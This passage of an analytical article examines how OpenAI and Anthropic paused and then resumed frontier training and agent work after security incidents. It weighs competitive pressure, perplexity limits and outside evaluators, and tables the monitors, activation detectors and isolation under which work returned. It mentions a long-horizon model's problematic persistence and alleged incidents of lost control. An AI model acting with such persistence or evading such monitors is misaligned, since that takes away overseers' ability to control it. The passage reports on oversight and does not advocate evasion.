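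On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called this a "north star" it was building towards. It restarted training on 1 October.

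The pause kept new agents off the market only briefly. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms, but released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, less than seven weeks after the restart. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost per task, according to OpenAI figures reported in Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new Astra is also OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development.

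### Whether the pauses covered interpretability agents

None of these sources says whether any restriction covered agents doing interpretability research. The restriction OpenAI imposed after the Hugging Face attack depended on what a run could do, whatever its subject, so an agent like Scribe would presumably have had to stop if it ran on a frontier model in those clusters. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to its new, more secure environments first, so interpretability agents may have returned before others if OpenAI counts their work among those workloads. The September pause applied only to the most capable models, so a team may have been able to continue with an older one.

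Anthropic restricted security evaluations and training environments, and interpretability researchers don't need either to explain a feature or a circuit. Meanwhile, the company was using interpretability methods to examine the models involved in the incidents, and its interpretability team has since made this kind of investigation a priority. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the examination of those models agents did.

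Groups outside the two companies were probably unaffected, since the restrictions applied to internal research systems and unreleased models. Parkhamchuk and Payne could have run their feature agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 throughout.

### Pausing while rivals continue

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported. Anthropic no longer commits to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

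The usual argument for such a clause is that a company that stops alone falls behind without making the world safer, because a less careful rival will build the same model anyway. A company can pause for six weeks and still lead if it is three months ahead, but not if it is three weeks ahead. So the commitment is weakest when the race is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to skip checks.

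The race was fairly close in November. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's general capability index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. It is hard to say whether a three-point lead is significant.

The clause doesn't stop Anthropic from pausing voluntarily, as it did that summer. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision the company says was unrelated to any security incident. But rivals can't easily rely on voluntary restraint. In August, OpenAI slowed down, while Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were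 preparing to go public.

Anthropic and OpenAI both now say they want to slow down together. Anthropic distinguishes one company's choices of safety over speed from "coordinated pacing" across the industry, which it wants to be lawful and verifiable. InfoCom reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed shared standards that would require a company to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed level of capability. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI said its own pause had hurt its competitive position, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. Hours before OpenAI published the proposal, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed legislation on the pace of development.

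As a basis for the limits, OpenAI suggests perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor has a lower one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the values are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning.

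A limit on perplexity would do little to restrict autonomy. The problem with OpenAI's long-horizon model was its persistence, and a lab could train a model to be more persistent, or give it more tools, without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI's suggested criteria for passing the first limit are more relevant because they concern how well people can monitor a model. If models write down less of their reasoning, meeting such criteria would probably require tools that read activations.

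Outside evaluators could help by showing each company that its rivals are keeping to the rules. On 12 September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. thezvi argues that the agreements OpenAI signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November offer less, because the evaluators get only "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

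ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That is the right place to look, but rivals who wait months for a published assessment cannot use it to check whether OpenAI is keeping to an 11-day pause. To make that check possible, the evaluators would need permission to confirm at short notice that a pause has started or ended, and the arrangement would have to cover every leading company.

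### What the companies took back

The table compares what each company stopped with the main safeguards under which the work returned.

| Restriction | Length | Safeguards on return |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of the long-horizon model | Undisclosed | A monitor for whole sessions |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Activation detectors, automated investigators, stronger isolation |
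| Anthropic: outside security evaluations | Probably under six weeks | Sealed environments, explicit limits, live monitoring |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | A classifier, with manual review for some |
| OpenAI: training and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | No internet access in training |

The restrictions could mean that the companies can reverse the drift towards agents. They stopped valuable work several times while competing closely and preparing to sell shares. OpenAI also withheld a model it had planned to release, and it still keeps frontier training off the live internet. Fear of disaster was probably not the only reason. California has sued OpenAI over what the state describes as 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro, so the company also has legal reasons to be careful.

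On the other reading, the pauses were short because competitive pressure was strong. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, and more capable, cheaper agents were on sale by mid-November. But the pauses could also have been short because engineers fixed the problems quickly. A better test of the pressure would be whether a company kept its agents stopped when its safeguards were not ready and a rival was pulling ahead. The September pause is the closest case, since rivals overtook GPT-6 Astra on some measures before OpenAI released the model's successor. However, the outside groups that had examined OpenAI's systems had not verified its fixes, so it is unclear whether the company restarted because the work was done or because it feared falling behind.

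The conditions under which companies restored their agents are better evidence of competitive pressure than how quickly they restored them. The companies reduced what their agents could reach, especially on the internet, and added software to watch them. None of the posts describes a return to approving each step or to a fixed menu of tools. At OpenAI, a person steps in when a monitor raises an alarm, so the agent's ordinary work no longer has to wait for a human. Amdahl's law favours this arrangement, which uses about a fifth more computing instead of hours of staff time. A pause of 11 days is also too short to make an interpretability team rebuild its work around narrower assistants, since waiting for the agents to return would take less effort.
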